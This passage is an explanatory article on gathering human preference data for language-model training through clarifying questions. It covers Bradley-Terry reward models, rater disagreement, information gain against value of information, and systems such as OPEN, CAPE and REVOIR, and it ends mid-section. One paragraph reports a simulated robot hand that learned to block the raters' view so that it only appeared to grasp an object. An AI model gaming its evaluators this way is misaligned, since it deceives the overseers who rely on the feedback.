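# Asking clarifying questions to gather human preference data for AI training

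## What does it mean to gather preference data by asking questions?

Developers train language models in two broad stages. First, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then adjust the model so that its replies suit the people who use it. For this they need preference data, which are records of what people want from a model. Most preference data consists of choices in which a rater, usually a paid worker, reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one.

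Clarifying questions are another way to gather preference data. When a request could have several good replies, the model asks a person a question, and the answer is recorded. The answer can show why the person prefers one reply, while a choice between two replies shows only which one they picked. But questions take up people's time, people answer carelessly or change their minds, and a model can ask about things that make no difference to its reply. It is still unclear whether the answers make better training data than simple choices between replies.

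### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers mostly use preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps, which are collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and training the policy.

To train a chatbot on preference data, the developer takes a request, samples two replies from the model and shows both to a rater, who picks one. After many thousands of such choices, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a reply and returns a numerical score for the reply. The language model itself is called the policy when it is seen as a rule for choosing what to write next. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy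 towards replies that score well. A penalty usually stops the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers repeat the cycle because the changed policy writes kinds of replies that no rater has yet judged.

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

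Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only differences matter. They also prove that when real choices do not follow the formula, training with enough data settles on the closest set of choice probabilities that the formula can express. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, making the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

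### What the choice leaves out

Suppose a user types only "suggest a dinner." A rater picks reply A, a chickpea curry that takes twenty minutes, over reply B, a beef stew that takes three hours.

The record now holds the request, the two replies and the letter A. The rater may have picked the curry because it contains no meat, because it is quick, or because the recipe was shorter and easier to read. These reasons predict different choices on the next pair. If that pair were a twenty-minute steak and a slow vegetable lasagne, a rater who cared about speed would pick the steak, while a vegetarian would pick the lasagne. The first record doesn't show which kind of rater chose the curry, or what the user eats.

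"Suggest a dinner" is an underspecified request because it does not say enough to settle which reply is best. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) formally describes what a rater does with such a request. In this account, the value of a reply depends on the user's intent, meaning what the user actually wants. The rater sees only the request, guesses the intent from its wording and chooses a reply based on that guess, so added context can reverse the choice.

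Raters' guesses about the user need not average out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of the people who type this request are vegetarian, and raters guess in the same proportion. The stew is useless to a vegetarian, so the curry scores 6 points higher. For a meat-eater, the stew scores 1 point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 99.8% of the raters who assume a vegetarian and 27% of those who assume a meat-eater choose the curry, or 49% overall. A reward model fitted to these choices will score the stew very slightly above the curry, yet averaged over all users the curry is worth 1.1 points more (0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1). Pooled choices favour the reply that wins most often, even if it is much worse for a minority of users. Pitis and colleagues note that this can serve some groups of users poorly.

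Casper and colleagues treat the general problem as one of partial observability, because raters cannot give informative feedback about what they can't see. In their robotics example, raters watched flat images of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on screen that looked the same as grasping. Someone rating dinner suggestions without seeing the user's diet is in a similar position.

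It also matters whose preference the rater is supposed to report. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told its 3,603 raters to follow their own opinion and not an outside rubric. Under that instruction, a vegetarian rater who picks the curry is correctly reporting his own preference, regardless of the user's diet.

Some datasets do include raters' reasons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters judge each pair on a graded scale and justify the choice in a sentence or two. These reasons would show whether the rater had speed or meat in mind, but not what the user wanted, since writing them gives the rater no new information about the user.

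### What one question would add

Suppose the model asks "Do you eat meat?" before suggesting anything, and the user says no. The curry is then clearly the better reply, and the record can include the answer alongside the request. A reward model trained on many such records can learn that people who don't eat meat prefer the curry by a wide margin, while people who do prefer the stew by a small one. The answer also applies to other pairs, including the steak and the lasagne. One question narrows the possibilities but still leaves some things open, such as how much time the user has to cook.

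Pitis and colleagues formalize this intuition by proving that the error in a predicted preference is never larger than the sum of two parts: the error the reward model would make given the true context, and the change in its prediction when it uses a guessed context instead. In the dinner case, the first part is the model's error in ranking dishes for a known vegetarian, and the second is how much the ranking changes when the model wrongly assumes the person eats meat. Asking a question can reduce only the second part. If reward models already predict preferences well when given the context, most of the remaining error comes from not knowing it. Pitis and colleagues hypothesize that developers might then do better to pay people to specify context than to rank replies to ambiguous requests. Their experiments offer some support, since 16 to 32 recorded choices were enough to infer a user's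 profile. One well-chosen question might provide as much information as many such choices, but only if the person answers it accurately.

A question can be too specific to be useful. Asking "Do you want the curry or the stew?" settles which of the two the person prefers, but it only repeats the original comparison, and the answer gives little information about what they would want for dinner tomorrow.

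### How much disagreement comes from the request?

Asking clarifying questions would matter little if underspecified requests were rare. Researchers have mostly studied how common they are by looking at disagreement between raters. Pitis and colleagues (2024) cited earlier work in which two people agreed on only about 65% of pairs. That figure is now out of date, and it doesn't separate underspecification from other causes of disagreement.

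In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why raters disagree. They used the individual judgments behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had previously released only combined labels. They counted a pair of replies as diverging when raters preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

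They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair. An underspecified task was a cause in 20% of the MultiPref disagreements and 22% of those in HelpSteer2. One such task was to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. In two fair readings of this request, one reply described itself in the role and the other printed a database prompt and waited for a command.

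Length figured more often, in 38% and 44% of disagreements, and errors in the replies accounted for 14% and 24%. Underspecification in the narrow sense, where a request has two distinct readings, therefore explains a minority of the disagreements. The share grows if it includes everything a user could have specified but didn't, since a model can ask about preferred length or difficulty just as it can ask about diet. The percentages can't simply be added, because the categories overlap and the figures rest on the researchers' own reading of small samples.

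More recent measurements also find that disagreement is common, but they don't settle its causes. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref and found that two screened experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 39% above, which covers four raters per pair and leaves out the slightest disagreements. Jha also compared the experts with ordinary crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them.

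In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.37 on daily life, which would include a request for dinner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports repeatedly encountering pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that even trained raters could not confidently choose.

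Preference judgments can also vary when the request and the person stay the same. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though the sample is tiny.

Ordinary preference data cannot separate the different causes of disagreement among raters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for anonymous choices in which raters must name a winner. An even split between curry and stew could mean that every rater is unsure and picks more or less at random, that half always want curry and half always want stew, or that nobody prefers either but the form forced them to pick. All three situations produce identical records but call for different responses: collecting more labels, tailoring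 replies to the user, or asking a question.

Two changes to the form would help. Having the same people judge the pair twice would reveal a lasting split, because raters would disagree with each other but repeat their own choices. Letting raters answer "neither" would reveal the third case. The proof assumes that raters with no preference pick either option with equal probability, and Saravanan and colleagues checked it only on synthetic data. Even with both changes, the records would show that raters fall into two lasting camps but not that the reason is a disagreement over meat.

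Standard reward models capture little of this variation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between two replies' scores could identify pairs that people disagree on, using a measure where 0.5 means guessing. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number reached 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other, which is better but still modest.

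Other developers remove the pairs that raters disagree about. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments of each pair that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed widely, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that raters had missed something. The high agreement they report therefore covers only the judgments they kept. Asking the user a question would presumably have resolved the disagreement over some of the discarded pairs.

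### Does context bring raters together?

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a direct test. They took 3,580 requests from five datasets used to evaluate language models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the requests as needing more context, and the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For someone making a pumpkin pie for the first time, the questions covered diet, the number of servings and the time available.

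Human evaluators then compared pairs of replies to 100 of these requests. Some saw only the request and the replies. Others saw the same replies along with the questions and one consistent set of answers. Three people judged each case, and Malaviya and colleagues measured the share of judgments that matched the majority. Across three pairings of models, that share rose from 70.7% to 75.0%, from 66.0% to 71.3% and from 71.3% to 74.0%. None of the rises was statistically significant. Language models acting as judges showed larger rises, of 8 to 11 points, and all of those were significant. (The measure starts high, since random picks by three people would score well above half, and it does not compare with the pairwise rates above.)

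For human evaluators, then, this is weak evidence that context reduces disagreement. It is better evidence that context changes which model they prefer, at least when the models had the answers too. When neither the models nor the evaluators had context, the evaluators preferred Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When both had the answers, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%.

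The set-up also differs from a real exchange. Each request came with about nine questions on average, rather than one, and a language model chose the answers instead of a user.

### Who answers, and what the answer is for

A model can ask a person questions in three settings. The first is ordinary use, where the model asks the user who wants the dinner. The answer concerns a real need, so the user has reason to answer truthfully but also to be impatient. Theorists sometimes describe this setting as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

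During labelling, the model or the developer puts clarifying questions to a rater. Raters will answer more questions than users will because they are paid to. But a rater doesn't need the response for a task of their own, such as cooking dinner, so they must either report their personal taste or imagine someone else's.

During training, the model can ask its questions to a simulated user, a second language model that plays a person based on a written description or a hidden intent. Simulated users can answer any number of questions instantly. Their answers depend on the description or intent and on the tendencies of the model playing them, so findings from simulated users may not hold for real people.

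Learning what people want by questioning them is much older than language models. Decision analysts measured a client's utilities, numbers for how much the client valued each outcome, by offering a choice between a sure thing and a gamble and varying the odds until the client was indifferent. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers let the learner choose which example a human should label next, so that effort went where the learner was least certain. Preference-based reinforcement learning used comparisons to train agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers from 2011. By 2017, Christiano and colleagues were using the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs to show raters. The questions in this work mostly had a fixed form, a choice between two options. *Inferring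 Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), which inferred people's goals from what they said, still listed learning to ask questions as future work. From 2023, language models wrote the questions themselves, in the GATE study among others.

The more recent work mixes two aims that need separate evidence. One is to train a model to ask questions. When a user says "suggest a dinner", the model should ask whether they eat meat or how much time they have if that would improve its suggestion, and otherwise suggest a dinner without asking. The answers serve the current conversation, and the developer may keep none of them. This kind of training can be done entirely with simulated users.

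Standard evaluation can penalize clarifying questions. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade replies to underspecified requests, replies that covered several readings at once averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

The other aim is to train a model on people's answers. The developer keeps the transcript of questions and answers with each person and uses it as preference data, either by attaching it to a choice between replies or by deriving new choices from it. This doesn't require a model to learn to ask questions, because a researcher could write them by hand and ask everyone the same ones.

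A model may meet the first aim by asking excellent questions and giving each user a better dinner, yet the stored answers may add nothing to a reward model's training that ordinary choices would not have added. Whether questions achieve the second aim is still open. A fair test would give two groups of raters equal time, with one spending an hour on comparisons and the other an hour answering questions. Researchers would then fit a reward model to each group's records and see which model better predicts what new people choose.

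## Which question is worth asking?

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so a model needs a way to choose which to ask. Researchers mostly use two measures. Expected information gain is how much, on average, a question should reduce uncertainty about what the person wants. Value of information is how much better the final reply should be if the model asks first, minus a penalty for asking. The two measures often favour the same question, but a question can reduce uncertainty without improving the reply.

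### Measuring uncertainty and value

Both measures start from a list of things the person might want, with a probability for each. Write θ for what the person wants and p(θ) for its probability. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0.

When the person answers, Bayes' rule updates the list. It multiplies each possibility's probability by the chance that someone who wanted it would give that answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so expected information gain averages over the answers y that a question q could receive:

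EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) H(θ | y, q)

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula, which goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. An answer can be unpredictable without being informative. If a model has already learned that someone likes curry and stew equally, it can't predict which they will pick tonight, but the pick won't reduce its uncertainty about their tastes.

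Value of information also needs a reward R(a, θ), which is how good reply a is for someone who wants θ:

VOI(q) = Σ p(y | q) max_a E[R(a, θ) | y, q] − max_a E[R(a, θ)] − cost(q)

The first term is the expected reward of the best reply after the person answers, and the second is the expected reward of the best reply without asking. The model should ask when the total is above zero. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases its rule for asking or acting on this comparison and shows that information gain is a special case of it. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the person's true intent, and asking is free, the value of a question equals its information gain. Under that reward, every drop in uncertainty counts, even one that leaves the reply unchanged.

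### An informative answer that changes nothing

Suppose 80% of the users who send a certain request want a short reply and 20% want a long one. The model gets a reward of 1 for the right length and 0 for the wrong one. If it doesn't ask, it should always write a short reply, for an expected reward of 0.80.

Now the model asks "Short or long?" and users answer wrongly 10% of the time, whichever length they want. Out of 100 users, 80 want a short reply, and 72 of them say so. The other 20 want a long reply, and 18 of them say so. Following the answers satisfies 72 + 18 = 90 users, so the expected reward rises to 0.90.

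If 20% of the answers are wrong, following them satisfies 64 + 16 = 80 users, the same as never asking. Of the 32 users who say "long", 16 want a long reply and 16 want a short one. Hearing "long" lowers the probability that a user wants a short reply from 0.8 to 0.5, a large change, but not enough to make a long reply the better choice. The answer still provides about 0.18 bits of information about which length the user wants.

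| Wrong answers | Information gain | Expected reward | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 bits | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.36 bits | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.18 bits | 0.80 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.08 bits | 0.80 | 0 |

An answer helps with the current reply only if it can change which reply is best. The benefit must also outweigh the user's effort in reading and answering the question. If that effort counts as a loss of 0.05, the model should ask only when fewer than 15% of answers are wrong.

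A 20% error rate is plausible. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their earlier choices. If their preferences were fixed and their errors were independent, a 20% error rate would produce that repeat rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

If asking carries no penalty, it can't lower the expected reward, because the model can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an assistant that updates its probabilities correctly and picks the best reply from a fixed set. The guarantee fails when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose 80% of users want short replies, and developers assume that 10% of answers are wrong when the real rate is 30%. The model follows the answers and satisfies 70 users in 100, ten fewer than if it had always written a short reply without asking. A wrong starting probability can also make asking worse than not asking. If 95% of users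 want short replies but the model assumes 80%, following answers with a 10% error rate satisfies 90 users in 100, while always writing a short reply would have satisfied 95.

Judging each question separately can also undervalue it. Suppose 80% of users want a short reply and the rest want a long one. The model can ask two questions about length, and each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time. With only one answer, the model can't satisfy more users than the 80% it would satisfy by always writing a short reply. If it asks both questions and writes a long reply only when both answers favor one, it satisfies about 90% (0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.896). A model that looks only one question ahead would miss this improvement because it would see no benefit in asking the first question.

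### Why training data changes the sum

These calculations measure the value of an answer by how much it improves one reply. A developer who keeps the answer can reuse it, which changes the result.

The simplest case is a user who comes back. Suppose a correct reply is worth 1, a wrong reply is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.15. If 10% of replies would be wrong without the user's answer, and the answer prevents those errors, it adds an average of 0.10 to one reply, which is too little to justify asking. If the user sends ten similar requests and the preference holds, the same answer adds 1.00 in total, and the 0.15 is subtracted only once.

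Answers that are useless individually can still be useful in aggregate. If the developer collects thousands of the answers that are wrong 20% of the time, about 68% will be "short". Knowing the error rate, the developer can calculate the true share of users who prefer "short", (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.80, and use it as the starting probability for every new user. But a developer who wrongly assumes a 10% error rate would get 72.5%, and collecting more answers would not correct the mistake.

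The full value of an answer is hard to calculate because no developer can list all the requests a trained model will later receive. Information gain is a reasonable substitute if the information concerns something that will matter again, such as whether someone eats meat. None of the question-choosing methods below estimates the value of an answer's effect on later training, so the case for asking more questions when the answers become training data rests on this kind of reasoning and not yet on measurements.

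### Testing questions against a list of candidates

To use either measure, a program needs probabilities for what people want and how they would answer. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) got these probabilities from a language model, in a simplified online shop. The shopper wants one of ten products of the same type, such as phone cases, and the program doesn't know which.

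Each product starts with a probability of 0.1. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes eight yes/no questions, then scores each possible answer against each product's description, giving 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. The program uses these scores to calculate how much entropy each question would leave on average, and asks the one that would leave the least.

Ten equally likely products represent 3.32 bits of uncertainty. A question that splits them five and five leaves 2.32 bits, while one that splits them nine and one leaves an average of 2.85. If the shop had to choose a product right after the answer, either question would raise its chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2. The even split is better only because it leaves less uncertainty for later questions to resolve. Choosing by information gain therefore favors the better question here, even though it looks only one question ahead.

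The results fit this reasoning. Across 150 shopping tasks, the method beat two baselines once it could ask more than one question, and it did better after three questions than they did after four. Both baselines used GPT-4, one told to act as a seller and the other prompted to reason before each question.

The scores of 0 make the method fragile, however. If a shopper answers one question wrongly, or GPT-4 misreads one description, the right product's probability drops to zero and no later answer can raise it. The experiment was unlikely to expose this weakness, because GPT-4 also simulated the shopper.

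### OPEN: letting statistics choose and a language model write

Most preferences aren't about a list of ten products. Handa and colleagues' system, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), describes a person by how much weight they give each feature in a set. The researchers tested it on recommending news articles, where one feature was whether an article discusses science.

GPT-4 first names ten features and ranks them by how much they are likely to matter. The program gives each feature a range of possible weights centred on zero, with wider ranges for higher-ranked features. It then creates many imaginary readers by drawing weights from these ranges. Each reader is one guess about what the real person likes.

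The program next considers comparisons between two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features. There are 45 ways to choose two features, which gives 990 possible comparisons. The program calculates the expected information gain of each and picks the comparison with the highest. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each side. After the answer, the program gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would have answered that way and draws a new sample of readers similar to them.

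OPEN allows for wrong answers through the Bradley-Terry model, which makes them likely only when two options are close. This suits someone who hesitates between similar options, but not someone who clicks without reading, because a careless answer to an easy question looks like strong evidence of unusual tastes.

Handa and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States and assigned 39 to 48 of them to each of six versions of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose the article they preferred in each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles, shown as headlines and opening lines. The score was the gain in prediction accuracy over the level before the first answer, added up over the session, so versions that learned early scored higher.

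OPEN scored best when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. Replacing its questions with comparisons written by GPT-4 lowered the score, and so did keeping its questions but having GPT-4 make the predictions from the transcript. Participants did much worse when they saw raw lists of features instead of questions in plain English, so the language model's wording mattered too.

However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions that participants answered in their own words did far better than either kind of comparison. OPEN's own prediction method is stronger, but it can't use free-text answers, so the study couldn't test open-ended questions with it. OPEN's advantage may therefore come more from how it keeps track of answers than from the form of its questions.

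Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features themselves, and predictions based on those rankings were less accurate than predictions from the weights OPEN had learned. People may know that they like both science and politics without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other. The study covers only one kind of task, though, and the ten features were fixed at the start. If GPT-4 left out something that a reader cared about, no question could cover it.

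### Learning the starting probabilities from other people

OPEN's starting probabilities come from a language model's guess about what matters. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a system that instead learns them from other users' complete preference profiles. CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together, so if a new user rejects a conversational tone, it can infer without asking that they are more likely to want formal definitions.

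CAPE represents each user's tastes as a point in a space and picks the question whose answer should narrow down that point the most. Another version picks the question whose answer is least predictable. Bose and colleagues chose between the two rules separately for each dataset. The system considers 15 possible preferences per task and may ask about five, while the average user cares about only two to four.

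CAPE was tested with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. On the scale used, 0% is a reply written with no knowledge of the user and 100% is a reply written from the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8%, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%.

A system that asks nothing and gives everyone the average user's preferences scored between 72% and 82% on the four datasets, or 75.5% on average. Most of CAPE's score therefore came from knowing what people in general want, and five questions added about 5 points. The choice of questions accounted for little of that gain. In a separate analysis, five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the ideal, while five random questions closed 21%. Choosing questions well reduced the number needed by about one per user.

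Random questions did nearly as well because the system can use the learned correlations to infer something from almost any answer. The same correlations would lead it to misjudge someone with an unusual mix of tastes, such as a user who wants both jokes and formal definitions. CAPE's model of answers allows for some random variation, but Bose and colleagues did not test it with people who contradict themselves or change their minds. Their simulated users gave minimal answers because a more talkative simulator had agreed with statements that the trained policy invented.

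### Deciding when to stop asking

All of these methods choose the next question without comparing its benefit with the burden of asking it. REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes that comparison. One of their test requests is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or one of several remakes.

A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation, which gives a rough set of probabilities. It also drafts five questions. For each question, the system simulates how a user with each intent would answer, updates the probabilities, drafts a reply and estimates how good the reply would be. It then subtracts a penalty for the words the user must read and write beyond a set limit. If the best question scores higher than replying immediately, the system asks it.

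Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with an otherwise identical version that optimized for information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, the information-gain version and another that asked until it was certain enough came close to REVOIR in correctness, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. The short-or-long example shows the same pattern, with some answers reducing uncertainty without improving the reply.

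The gains in correctness were smaller. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.495 out of 1 when it answered without asking questions and 0.553 with REVOIR, which asked 5.6 questions on average. With about four questions, REVOIR scored 0.544, barely above the 0.541 the same model scored when simply prompted to reason and choose when to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher answering directly than with any method that asked questions, because it listed the actors from several versions of the film and the grading didn't penalize length. Zhang and colleagues' grader had also favoured replies that covered several interpretations.

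REVOIR did better on household tasks such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences, like non-dairy milk. When its prompt included example users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. This comparison also relied on simulated users.

The value of asking a question also depends on whether users can correct a reply. If they can, a wrong first reply does less harm, and the correction shows what the user wanted. With Llama-3.1-8B and the largest word budget, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per request, with an added 1.3 corrections per request. The information-gain version still used more than eight questions per request.

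REVOIR depends on the true intent being among its five guesses and on its simulated answers resembling real ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the second condition by making the user reply to 20% of questions with phrases like "Just go with your best guess," and REVOIR kept its advantage. But dismissive replies only withhold information. Wrong answers, which eliminated the question's value in the short-or-long example, point the assistant to the wrong response. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

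### Telling people what to look at

An answer's quality depends partly on whether the person knows what the question is about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this with robots. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it upright and away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot then learns the wrong lesson about how close it should pass to people, and standard methods use their first questions to correct it.

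Merker and colleagues sort the features of the task into three groups before asking anything. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the person taught well, and it assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. It discards what it learned about the neglected features and starts again without assuming anything about them. It then picks the pair of movements with the highest information gain and asks the person which is better. The pairs differ mainly in the neglected features, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about those.

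In simulation, these corrected starting beliefs did better than standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 setups. The largest improvement was 30.8%, in one setup after four questions.

The robot can also explain itself by naming the neglected feature and asking the person to focus on it. Twelve people tried all four combinations of standard or corrected beliefs, with or without the explanation. They answered ten questions on each of two tasks for every combination. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer having them, and some wanted to weigh all the features together.

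In this study the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected, so its diagnosis was always right. In simulations, when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and performed worse at first. The simulations also showed that when only one feature needed attention, the explanations helped at first, but performance then fell as more answers came in. People who consider only the distance to a person reveal nothing about how to trade it off against keeping the cup upright. Raters told to judge replies only on length could cause the same problem for a chatbot, but Merker and colleagues did not test language models.

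### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also save raters' time without writing any questions, by choosing which pairs of replies to show them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing these pairs.

For each request, Melikidze and colleagues collected replies from 30 language models. A set of small reward models scored every reply, and the spread of their scores indicated how uncertain the prediction was. A selection rule picked two replies, a judge labelled the better one, and the reward models trained on the new label before the next batch. The researchers then used each finished dataset to train a chatbot and, separately, a new reward model. The figures below are gains over the untrained starting model, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

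| How the pair is chosen | Gain for the chatbot | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| One probably good and one probably bad reply (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large and a small model from one family (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Of these methods, InfoMax comes closest to choosing questions by information gain, but it trained a worse chatbot than random choice did. It trained a slightly better reward model than random choice, but the difference was smaller than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as real. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked well for both. The 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB trained a better chatbot than 60,000 chosen at random.

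Melikidze and colleagues suggest that comparing a clearly good reply with a clearly bad one gives a cleaner training signal than comparing two similar replies. The comparisons that reduce a reward model's uncertainty therefore don't always improve the chatbot, just as a question can have high information gain but low value of information.

Other researchers disagree about which pairs are best. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that nearly tied pairs are best because they are the most ambiguous. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that selects uncertain pairs and then filters them by the gap in scores, and found that random choice was hard to beat at the same budget.

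*ActiveUltraFeedback* used labels from a language model that scored replies for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. This kind of scoring suits pairs in which one reply is simply worse. But the model has no dietary needs or preferences of its own, so the experiment can't show which pairs would reveal most about differences between people. A rule that looks for large gaps in quality would tend to skip the curry and the stew because both are good suggestions, even though a question about meat would help most with that pair.

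## How are models trained to ask?

The methods in the previous section calculate which question to ask during the conversation. Developers can instead train the language model to ask useful questions without this calculation. Ordinary preference training appears to push models towards answering immediately, so researchers have changed what the training rewards. Most of their methods reward a question based on the reply it makes possible.

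### Why ordinary labels favour an immediate answer

In ordinary preference labelling, a rater reads the conversation so far and compares two candidates for the model's next turn. Suppose the user asks for a dinner suggestion, and the candidates are a beef stew recipe and the question "Do you eat meat?" The rater can judge the recipe immediately. The question could lead to a better recipe later, but the rater never sees it. A rater who eats meat has even less reason to choose the question, because the stew already suits them. If most raters pick the stew, the reward model learns to give questions low scores, and training against those scores makes the policy stop asking them.

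Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, and the evidence for it is indirect. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) reported that RLHF correlated negatively with a model's attempts to ask follow-up questions, which Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) cite in *STaR-GATE* as a reason for training models to ask. But RLHF changes a model in many ways, so the correlation can't show that judging one turn at a time caused the decline. A direct test would train the same model on two sets of labels, one from raters who saw only the question and one from raters who also saw the reply it led to, and count how often each version asked.

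### How often do models ask?

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench to measure how models respond when a request leaves out something essential. They had a language model remove or blur details that the answer depended on in 400 problems from tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In their example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The shortened version says only that "a patient presents with chest pain" and asks for a diagnosis from a heart tracing. A checklist records what is missing, and a second language model plays the user, revealing a detail only when the tested model asks for it.

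In 12.4% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every missing detail before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 11.8%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not describe today's assistants. The measure is also strict, since a model that asks about only three of four missing details fails.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often models asked any questions on a separate set of vague tasks. By default, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on 11.8% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 on 17.7%. These percentages match two and three tasks out of 17, so they are only weak evidence. When Zhao and colleagues reserved the first turn for clarification, the rates rose to 70.6% and 64.7%.

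### Judging a question by the reply it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to collect "double-turn preferences", which annotators give after the conversation has run one step further. An annotator sees a request, several possible clarifying questions and a direct answer. They respond to each question and read the model's reply, then choose the question or direct answer they prefer, based on whether they ended up with what they wanted.

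Several annotators do this for the same request, and each may have a different intent. If k people take part, the score of a question q is the share of them who get the right final answer:

score(q) = (1/k) Σ 1[final answer for person i = answer person i wanted]

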